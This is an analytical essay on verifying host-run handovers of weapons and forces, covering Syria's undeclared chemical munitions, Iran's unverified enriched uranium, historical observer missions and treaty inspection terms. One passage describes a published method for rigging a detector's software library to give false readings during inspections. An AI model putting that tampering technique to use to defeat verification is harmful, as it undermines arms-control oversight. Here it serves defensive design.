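Assad's government collapsed in December 2024. The OPCW wrote to the Syrian embassy on 9 December to ask whether the known weapons sites were secure and whether anyone had moved material or documents. Embassy staff replied that they could not forward the letter for the time being. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias worried that ongoing air strikes would destroy evidence or spread contamination, and that dangerous chemicals might disappear.

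OPCW inspectors returned in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 places and judged that at least four could belong in the declaration. At that pace, visiting 100 would take about five years.

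The first chemical traces came in 2025, when inspectors dug into the contents of decaying buried barrels and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, refers to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a site that Syria had never declared.

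The new authorities opened their archives and let inspectors question former weapons experts. They handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026, and by October the total had passed 100,000 documents. When Assad was in power, inspectors could also ask for documents and witnesses, but the officials who answered them worked for the government that was hiding the weapons.

Syria's cooperation did not remove every custody problem. Also in January 2026, inspectors visiting locations around Aleppo learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site Syria had reported to them. The Syrian army opened an investigation and shared preliminary findings. In its report, the OPCW did not say what the cylinders contained or whether anyone has recovered them. A government that wants to disclose everything can still lose items from a poorly guarded site, and the OPCW was again depending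 on the host to investigate itself.

On 17 March the OPCW's staff had to leave Syria because security was deteriorating. They resumed work in April, and at the beginning of May a team went to several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. The team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as separate chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

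The types of munition made the discovery more serious. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The rockets were the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, which had led to the original agreement.

In June 2026 Syria corrected the inherited declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions. It regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August the Syrian authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs inside the country, and OPCW staff verified the work. This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

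Unlike the chemicals removed in 2014, the bombs did not go abroad, so no foreign government counted them on arrival. An October 2025 decision by the OPCW's executive council allows faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, but requires a verification plan and the preservation of evidence of past attacks.

Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's director-general in the summer of 2026, gave the organisation's latest account to its annual conference on 24 November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, reported her speech. She praised the government's cooperation and said that early that month a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work.

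A budget shortfall may prevent that. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full, and Dallafior told staff that deployments to Syria would pause in December.

### The dispute over blame

Governments disagreed about what the May discovery proved. Britain's delegate to the Security Council called it further proof that Assad had set out to deceive the world, and France's said the hidden programme was only beginning to emerge. Russia, formerly Assad's main foreign backer, objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the substances. Its delegate wanted a "depoliticised" examination and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical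 weapons found in Syria* (2026).

China raised a related concern that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies had exceeded their authority, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026), which cites no specific case. China and Russia both welcomed the destruction of the bombs in September, but Russia maintained its legal objection. In November, its representative to the OPCW called the mechanism for attributing responsibility in Syria illegitimate, according to TASS's *Russia warns of attempts to encroach on UN Security Council powers*.

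Russia's objection has some merit. Assad had been gone for 17 months when inspectors found the munitions, and no outsider had watched the sites in between, so nobody can trace an unbroken chain of custody from his army to the inspectors. The Islamic State group had used mustard agent three times, so the army was not the only possible holder of chemical weapons in Syria. The new government also benefits from blaming its predecessor.

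Still, aerial bombs are air force weapons, and these matched the types used in attacks that investigators had already attributed to the Syrian air force. The documents found with the munitions may settle who made and hid them, but until analysts have studied those papers, Assad's forces are by far the most likely source. The old declaration was incomplete whoever hid the bombs, because it did not list them.

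### The removal judged from 2026

The case for the 2014 removal rests on its scale. Ships carried most of Syria's 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country during the war, and plants abroad destroyed everything the ships carried. Assad's air force could no longer drop those chemicals, and nobody could loot them when his government fell. The 42 bombs destroyed in August weigh very little by comparison, although no one yet knows how much is left to find.

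The case against the removal is that even a small remaining stock was enough for further attacks. If the bombs found in May belonged to the same stock as those used in 2017, Syria kept working weapons while foreign governments celebrated the removal as a success, and later used some of them. The agreement had also spared Assad the air strikes threatened in 2013, and he kept that benefit after the last shipment of chemicals left Syria. The OPCW's harshest penalty came seven years later, when Syria lost its voting rights and some other rights in the organization.

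The first argument seems stronger as a judgement on the 2013 decision. If governments had refused to move anything until the declaration was complete, the chemicals would have stayed in the war zone, possibly for years, since inspectors are still working on the declaration. The second is a fair criticism of what followed. Governments had the most influence over Syria while air strikes were still a threat, and inspectors spent most of those months on the chemicals Syria had declared.

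The inspectors' formal findings have held up better than Üzümcü's announcement. They reported the destruction of the chemicals that Syria had handed over but refused to certify that nothing else remained, and both positions have proved right so far. At the time, they could not have been sure that anything else did remain. Iraq's records had similar gaps, and almost all of its missing weapons turned out to have been destroyed.

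## Iran's enriched uranium, shipped out in 2015 and out of sight since 2025

In December 2015 Iran sent more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under that year's nuclear deal with six world powers. IAEA inspectors had tracked the material for years and could verify it. Iran later built up a new and more dangerous stock, which no inspector has seen since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later the United States and Iran agreed in outline to dilute that stock, but fighting resumed within weeks and inspectors are still waiting for access.

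### The 2015 shipment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to 3 to 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The 2015 deal limited Iran for 15 years to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. A ship took most of the surplus to Russia on 28 December that year, and Iran received natural uranium in return. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the cargo included all of Iran's 20% uranium that was not already in reactor fuel plates.

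Most of Iran's stock was uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges process as a gas and operators store as a solid in steel cylinders. To measure it, inspectors weigh a full cylinder and subtract the weight of the empty one. They determine the enrichment by holding a detector against the steel to measure gamma rays from the uranium-235, and a laboratory can check the result on a small sample. A cylinder with 100 kilograms of the compound holds about 68 kilograms of uranium, of which about 3.4 kilograms is uranium-235 at 5% enrichment. After these measurements, inspectors seal the cylinder.

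The inspectors also knew how much uranium Iran should have. They had followed production at its main enrichment plant for most of a decade, and since January 2014 an interim deal had given them daily access to both enrichment plants. They could compare what went into the plants with what came out, so a missing cylinder would have shown up as a shortfall in the accounts. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors had been present for only three months when the first chemicals left by ship.

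The main nuclear sanctions on Iran would end only after the IAEA reported that Iran had completed certain steps, including reducing its stockpile of enriched uranium and removing centrifuges. The agency made that report on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day. Iran would therefore have lost money for every week it delayed the inspectors' checks.

### How the inspectors lost track

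The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In February 2021, Iran ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets them visit more places. The inspectors could still measure the uranium itself.

The inspectors' last figures, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), are for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material and estimated the other 8 kilograms from operating records and information from Iran. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has said that the 60% stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this does not mean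 Iran has a bomb, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that the agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month because a state could divert enough for a weapon in a short time. By December 2026, nobody had checked Iran's stock for nearly 18 months. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge and can no longer give the stock's size, composition or location.

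Iran did let inspectors back into some undamaged sites. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, under which inspectors visited four facilities in Tehran and the power reactor at Bushehr. On 20 November the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution demanding fuller reporting, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

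Satellite images have revealed little about the uranium since 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles might have been removing cylinders of uranium or bringing earth to block the entrance against another attack. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, a statement for the Arms Control Association, Kelsey Davenport (2026) judged that most of the 60% uranium was probably intact but inaccessible underground. In late October Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).

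In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared uranium to weapons or unknown purposes, but it did not find that Iran had done so. The IAEA's board has formally found Iran in non-compliance, but Al-Monitor (2026) notes that this finding concerns Iran's earlier failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. An American official read it out to reporters, and Axios' *READ* (2026) published the transcript.

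The two governments agreed to decide what to do with the enriched uranium through a mechanism they had yet to negotiate. The "minimum methodology" would be dilution on site under IAEA supervision. They gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal but set no date for inspectors to return and did not require Iran to declare where the uranium was. Iran also promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was, but no outsider knew what state the programme was in.

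The memorandum reversed the 2015 sequence, since Iran could start earning from oil sales before inspectors had seen any of its uranium. Washington would allow the sales as soon as the memorandum was signed, but nuclear talks would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, shipping and economic clauses. Most sanctions would stay until a final deal, so Iran still had something to gain from inspections. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group that favours a hard line on Iran, told Fortune (2026) that Iran had put its "wish list" into the text. Grossi welcomed the IAEA's role but called the dilution "a very complex operation", according to the Daily Sabah.

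A week after the signing, Grossi and Tehran publicly disagreed about inspections. Davenport (2026) recounts in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that on 24 June Grossi told reporters inspections would take place and that he would soon work out dates and places with Iran. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, wrote the same day that there was no plan for access to the attacked sites or the uranium, and that access would wait for the final agreement.

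The ceasefire ended within days. The United States struck Iran after blaming it for drone attacks on two ships, and began a larger round of strikes on 7 July. A week later, neither side had formally declared the memorandum void, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

Araghchi said in an interview published on 20 November that the memorandum was no longer in effect because Washington had violated a key provision (Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi*). On 5 December he called it an "available basis" for new talks, according to the Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). These statements are compatible, because the memorandum's text could still serve as a draft for a new agreement even though neither government is carrying it out. The United States is again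 blockading Iranian ports, and the Strait of Hormuz is closed.

The wording on uranium would need the most work. Araghchi insists that the enriched material stay in Iran and serve the country's needs. That fits the promise to dilute it on site, but the word "minimum" let the Americans ask for more. Davenport thought in the summer that Trump wanted the diluted uranium shipped abroad. By late November Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Trump has put off a decision on further action until January.

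### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that no state can give safe access to sites under attack, and that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its staff for safety reasons. He cited rules of treaty law that excuse a state when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

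The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. In its report of 13 November, the agency took a softer tone and asked for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* in the Hürriyet Daily News. Two days later Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had definitively ended. At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they cited Grossi as saying that no technical reason now prevented access.

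Iran's safety argument is strong for the weeks when bombs were falling, but inspectors' access to Bushehr weakens it as a general excuse. Iran told the IAEA of four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and inspectors were working there at the start of June. They returned in September, after American strikes on military targets in the Bushehr area in July. FDD (2026), Stricker's group, attributes this access to pressure from Russia, which built the reactor. A functioning power station is a safer place to work than a collapsed tunnel that American leaders have threatened to bomb again. But Iran also owes the agency a written report on the damaged sites and their uranium, which it could send without admitting inspectors.

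Such a report would also be dangerous for Iran, because an attacker could use a list of places where the uranium survived to choose targets. On 18 November Iran's mission in Vienna claimed that information from inspectors could help others target its facilities, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial that rejects the claim and calls transparency the surest protection against attack. Gharibabadi has suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to gauge how well American weapons had worked. Iraq made similar complaints in the 1990s, with some justification. Regular inspections also did not protect Iran's main enrichment plants from being bombed.

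The Western powers' point about technical obstacles does not address this fear. The IAEA has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. In February, for example, it offered to examine the design of one plant at an office in Tehran instead of on site. Iran would have avoided a visit but would still have had to disclose the design information.

Another of Iran's conditions is that the IAEA condemn the strikes. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to do so (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). A lasting ceasefire would make the sites safer to visit but would not meet this condition.

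### Removal or dilution in place

Dilution, which specialists call down-blending, means mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or slightly enriched uranium. Operators can feed gas from two cylinders into one pipe and collect the mixture in a third cylinder. Under the interim deal, Iran diluted about half of its uranium gas enriched to 20% to below 5% in early 2014, and IAEA inspectors verified the work.

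Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the quantities are simple to calculate. If all 440.9 kilograms are at 60%, they contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. To dilute them to 5%, Iran would have to add about 5,650 kilograms of natural uranium, making about 6.1 tonnes. Observers would measure both ingredients and the product. If someone had swapped a cylinder of 60% uranium for a weaker one, the uranium-235 going in would be less than the amount in the inventory.

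| | Shipping the uranium out | Diluting it in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| What observers measure | Each cylinder before departure, then the receiver's record | Both ingredients and the mixture |
| How long they must watch | Until the receiver takes delivery | As long as the mixture stays in Iran |
| How Iran could reverse it | Enrich other uranium | Re-enrich the mixture, or enrich other uranium |
| What Iran must accept | Loss of the material and reliance on a foreign state | Inspectors at the mixing plant and later at the store |

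Dilution can be reversed, but only with a lot of enrichment work, which engineers measure in separative work units. On idealised assumptions, raising the present stock from 60% to 90% would take about 560 units, if the waste came out at 20%. Raising the diluted uranium back to 60% would take about 11,400, or twenty times as much. Iran would need many working centrifuges and a good deal of time, during which inspectors at the store should notice that cylinders were missing.

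This protection depends on how much inspectors know about Iran's centrifuges. They have had no access since 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuges, and they do not know where one declared enrichment plant is. If Iran has a large hidden plant, storing 6 tonnes of 5% uranium nearby is much riskier than sending it abroad. A hidden plant would also limit what removing the 60% stock could achieve, because Iran also had 6,024 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5% before the attacks. The 2015 shipment had a similar limit, which took longer to appear. None of that uranium came back, but within ten years Iran had enriched nearly 10 tonnes more.

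Removal is the safer choice for outside governments because it ends the risk from that material once the receiver has it. But Iran has repeatedly refused it, and the present stock stays enriched to 60% while the argument continues. Davenport proposes a reasonable compromise in which Iran would dig out the uranium and dilute it under IAEA supervision, then sell it, send it to an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan, or store it above ground under continuous monitoring. Because dilution would come first, Iran could begin before the two governments had agreed on where the uranium should end up. The diluted uranium would also be less dangerous if thieves or attackers got hold of a cylinder during transport.

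### Rebuilding the baseline

Whichever method the governments choose, inspectors would first have to find out what is there. Former officials who took part in earlier Iran talks expect that to be a "heavy slog", according to Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be*. The IAEA has asked for a special report on the affected material, updated design information and inspections to check both. In practice the work would probably go like this:

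1. Iran reports where each cylinder is, whether it is damaged and whether anyone has moved it since 13 June 2025.
2. Inspectors and Iranian officials agree on routes, equipment and safety rules, and crews clear unexploded bombs and rubble. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic, corrosive gas, so even a small leak would stop work.
3. Inspectors watch the tunnel entrances during the digging, so that nobody can take a cylinder away before they have measured it.
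4. They identify each cylinder, weigh it, measure its enrichment and seal it again.
5. They compare the results with their records from before the attacks, and estimate from samples and wreckage how much uranium leaked out of broken cylinders.
6. They look for uranium and centrifuges elsewhere, which would require much wider access than Iran now allows.

If the cylinders are found intact and match the old records, the fourth and fifth steps could settle most doubts about the 60% stock. Inspectors do not need to know everything that happened to a cylinder during the gap if the same uranium is still inside. The 8 kilograms they had only estimated before the attacks contain less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms.

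Broken cylinders would be much harder to account for. If the crews recovered 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly the benchmark. It might have leaked into the rubble, or Iran might have taken it out and broken some empty cylinders to hide the removal. Samples could show that uranium had escaped, but an estimate of how much had leaked in a collapsed tunnel could easily be wrong by several kilograms. Governments would have to decide whether to accept that margin, preferably before the digging starts.

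A complete recovery would not rule out new production. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the bombed tunnel network, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran could in principle have used this plant, or one it never declared, to enrich part of its other uranium. To check, inspectors would also have to measure the 5% and 20% stocks and use factory records, which Iran controls, to work out how many centrifuges it has built since 2021.

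## How to design an observer mission for a host-run exit

Observers had very different results in the cases from 1962 to 2026, as the table shows.

| Case | Who held and moved the assets | What observers saw | What they could not see | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet forces | 42 missiles and 42 bombers on ships | Warheads in storage | The missile figure was true, but 98 tactical warheads stayed until December |
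| Laos, 1962 | North Vietnamese forces | About 40 soldiers leaving | Jungle trails and Pathet Lao territory | No reliable total, out of an estimated 10,000 |
| Angola, 1989–91 | Cuban forces | A net 50,000 soldiers leaving | The size of the force beforehand | No reports of troops left behind |
| Namibia, 1989 | South African forces and SWAPO fighters | South African bases; little of the border in April | SWAPO's bases in Angola | About 1,600 fighters had crossed; South Africa had claimed up to 6,000 were ready to invade |
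| Iraq, 1991 | Iraqi forces | The destruction of 48 missiles | The secret destruction of 85 more | Iraq had destroyed almost all its hidden weapons |
| Syria, 2014 | Syrian personnel as far as the port, then foreign ships | Chemicals at the port and at plants abroad | Most of the road journey; undeclared stores | Dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, found in 2026 |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran, then a ship to Russia | Uranium, measured from production onwards | Any undeclared plant | None of it came back, but Iran enriched more |
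| Iran, since June 2025 | Iran | None of the enriched stock | Where it is and how much survives | Still unknown |

Four operations successfully removed the items on the list: the missiles from Cuba, the soldiers from Angola, Syria's declared chemicals and Iran's 2015 shipment. In each case the assets were bulky and had to pass through a few places that outsiders could watch. The holder also had a reason to let them watch, because it wanted something that depended on being believed, such as an end to sanctions or South Africa's departure from Namibia.

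The pattern has several exceptions. Observers in Angola had no independent count of the Cuban force, yet the withdrawal appears to have been complete. UNSCOM had far stronger rights in Iraq but still could not establish what had happened to weapons that mostly no longer existed. In Cuba and Syria, the operations accounted for everything on the list but missed unlisted weapons.

There are too few cases to separate the effect of good design from the effect of a willing host. Good terms probably can't stop a host that is determined to cheat, but they can help an honest host show that it complied and make cheating riskier for a host that is undecided.

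### The terms to negotiate

Negotiators can borrow wording for many of these terms from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. The two governments had little trust in each other and wrote the treaty's inspection protocol in great detail. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the protocol.

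Observers need to check the baseline inventory before anything moves, because they can seldom reconstruct it afterwards, as Iraq's secret destruction of weapons showed. INF inspectors began in July 1988 by visiting each other's missile sites with tape measures to "count and record," as an American officer put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*. The agreement should also give the host a few months to correct its list without penalty, an opportunity Iraq never had.

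Observers should cover every exit. At Fallujah in 1991, inspectors stood at one gate while Iraqi drivers left by another. The INF protocol let inspectors patrol the perimeter and stand at every exit. No vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had inspected it. If the host can bring in replacements, as Cuba did in Angola, observers should also record arrivals.

**Transport, language and communications.** UN police in Namibia had to ask for lifts from the force they were monitoring. If a host will not let observers drive themselves, a deadline for getting them to the site is a reasonable substitute. Under the INF protocol, the host provided transport but had to get the team to the site within nine hours of the time set for naming the site. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the host's language. Teams at factory gates could use their own radios on patrol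 but relied on the host for telephone lines to their embassy. INF inspectors' visas lasted at least two years, whereas Syria later gave inspectors visas for only six months.

**Staff and records.** Syria opened its archives to inspectors only after Assad fell. An agreement should name the offices whose records observers may see and allow interviews without an official in the room. It should also let observers take copies away the same day, to prevent a standoff like the one in an Iraqi car park in 1991.

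**Challenge inspections.** A right to visit undeclared sites is weaker if the host learns the destination early, as Angola probably did when it flew UN teams around the south. INF inspectors named their site only after landing in the country, but they could choose only among declared facilities. A handover agreement would need to allow the same late notice for undeclared sites.

Observers should be free to use information that is independent of the host, such as suppliers' records, satellite pictures and intelligence tips. Soviet serial numbers, for example, helped UNSCOM identify missiles that Iraq had blown up. In return, the host could reasonably ask that governments supplying tips receive only the published findings, because American eavesdropping under cover of UNSCOM gave Iraq a real grievance.

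**Refused access.** Iran and the IAEA are still arguing about whether danger excuses Iran from admitting inspectors. A better agreement would settle in advance what happens after a refusal. The host could keep observers out of a building for safety or secrecy, but nothing could leave the site in the meantime, and the host would have to offer other proof by a fixed date. If it didn't, the observers would report the refusal and the next payment would be delayed.

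Consequences can increase gradually. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence first with requests for clarification and focused investigations. The verifier could then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, a temporary pause in the activity or a partial penalty. Governments can then respond to a locked door without having to either ignore it or abandon the agreement.

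### Equipment both sides can trust

Observers need instruments to measure most dangerous assets, and both sides have reason to distrust the instruments. The host fears that a device will collect secret information, perhaps by recording a warhead's design along with its radiation, while the observer fears that the host may have altered the device to give false readings.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains the specialist terms for each side's check of the equipment. In *certification*, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and will not store or transmit secrets. In *authentication*, the observer gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it.

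The two checks conflict. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could examine the equipment for eight hours and partly dismantle it, with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between uses. These rules protected the host's secrets but also gave its technicians opportunities to tamper with the equipment.

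Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated what such technicians might do. They altered a software library so that a radiation detector counted some gamma rays twice, but only during the hours of a known inspection. A host could then remove a tenth of a weapon's nuclear material and still get a nearly normal reading. Because the change was in the library, a check of the detector's main program would not find it.

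Joint inspection of the equipment reduces the risk for both sides. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation examined a full-scale model of the scanning equipment the Americans planned to use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The INF protocol also let the host examine equipment at the border each time it arrived, with the inspectors watching. The equipment then went into a store that neither side could open alone. For most inspections, the host's escort took any photographs the inspectors requested, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print.

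The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* sets a similar general standard. Both sides must approve a device, which must perform only the agreed tasks and be unable to acquire sensitive information.

Even with a jointly approved design, each side wants the last private look at the machine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, propose a way round this in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*:

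1. The two sides design the device together and exclude any part that either does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The observer picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Any others become spares under joint seal.
4. The observer's technicians take the second copy apart at home.
5. Both sides test the first copy and use it for the inspection.

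The observer never has to dismantle the copy that measured the warhead, so the host's secrets stay safe. The host does not know which copy will go to the observer's laboratory.

Suppose there are ten copies, the observer picks one at random to use and another to take home, and its technicians can recognise any tampering in the copy it takes home. A host that rigs all ten is certain to be caught. If it rigs only one, there is a 10% chance that the observer will use that copy. The host's best choice is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the observer will use a rigged copy and take home a clean one, but also a 50% risk that the observer will take home a rigged one. If the observer takes two copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to 17.5%.

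These odds hold only if nobody interferes with the chosen copies after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive.

Tamper-evident seals help protect instruments between uses. The IAEA puts them on its own cameras as well as on nuclear material, according to its *Small device big effect*. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* reports that the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021.

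Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state with private access to a device could defeat most seals, locks and passwords, so they propose an additional test. Before handing over the device, the inspector runs it through a secret series of random settings and records the results. The inspector repeats the series when the device comes back, and a difference too large to be random noise suggests tampering. In a trial with a gamma-ray detector, this method detected two kinds of tampering.

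Another approach is to build simpler instruments. Nobody can yet physically inspect every part of a modern digital chip, because its features are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) therefore describes a device with analogue circuits, which are easier to check. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium dummy without revealing other details of the uranium's composition.

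In 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still considered authentication an open problem. Negotiators can avoid some of this problem by choosing the simplest instrument that can make the necessary measurement, such as a tape measure, which gives neither side much to fear.

### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which workers were still assembling at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The difference that mattered was the length of the second stage inside, which was 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history.

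From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk plant and monitored its gates day and night. They could patrol the fence but could not go inside. According to The Moscow Times (2015), this was unusual for Soviet officials because Votkinsk was one of the country's most important secret factories. A Soviet team monitored a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, in the same way. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left that plant, and the Soviet inspectors at first measured large cargo with a tape and a fixed rod (Federation of American Scientists).

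The protocol required large shipments to go through one main gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, both monitored by sensors, and aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency. The host had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh, measure and scan it, and eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened and look inside.

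The American scanner, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. By early 1990 the Americans considered it ready, but Soviet officials objected that it stored data on magnetic tape and raised concerns about X-ray safety and operating procedures. The Federation of American Scientists gives the official American account of what followed. On 1 March the Soviet side refused to let a railcar go through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the problem.

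On 9 March Soviet officials announced that they were moving the railcar out. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, used the separate right to have the canister opened, and his inspectors looked inside. Two more missile railcars left that day after a manual inspection but without a scan.

The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the protest reflected concern that conservative critics would use unresolved disputes to attack new arms treaties. After five days at Votkinsk, experts from both countries agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the scanner effective. The scanner was in use by the end of the month.

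The right to open canisters was crude, but it gave the inspectors another way to identify a missile when the host blocked their main method. They could not have identified it from outside measurements alone. An observer mission should have a similar fallback for every important instrument.

Gate monitoring lasted until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. It suited both sides because the host could keep its secrets behind the fence while observers checked what came out. But inspectors at Votkinsk would have learned nothing about a missile assembled at another factory.

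The arrangement also had an advantage that many handovers lack, because each government knew that if it mistreated the inspectors, the other could retaliate at its own gate. When only one side is giving something up, the agreement needs another source of pressure.

### Paying in stages

One way to put pressure on the host is a *staged exchange*, in which the other party pays or lifts sanctions in instalments, each after observers have verified a step. The 2015 deal with Iran followed this order, but the June 2026 memorandum let Iran sell oil before inspectors had seen its uranium.

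A staged exchange is weakest near the end. Suppose a state will receive $10 million for each of ten shipments of weapons. After nine shipments, it can earn only $10 million more. If keeping the last shipment is worth $15 million to it, it will stop there.

The payer could offer $5 million for each of the first nine shipments and $55 million for the last. The holder would then have good reason to finish, but it would have to trust the payer to hand over more than half the money after the last weapon had gone. A third party could hold the money to reassure both sides.

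Part of the reward should depend on a period of searching after the last declared item leaves, because a larger final payment does not solve the problem of undeclared weapons. A state with eleven batches could declare and deliver ten, collect the full reward and keep the eleventh. It also helps if the other party can suspend the benefit later, as it could with an annual payment or a licence to export oil. Other governments had much less influence over Syria once the threat of air strikes had passed.

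A holder may still finish without such pressure, as Cuba did in Angola, but negotiators cannot count on the same luck elsewhere.

### Wording the findings

Payments and sanctions may depend on a few sentences in the observers' report, so those sentences need to match the evidence. A UN team faced this problem in Lebanon in 2005, after the Security Council had required Syria to withdraw its forces. On 26 April, Syria wrote that it had done so. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council that he had not yet been able to verify this and had sent a team, as he recalled in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005).

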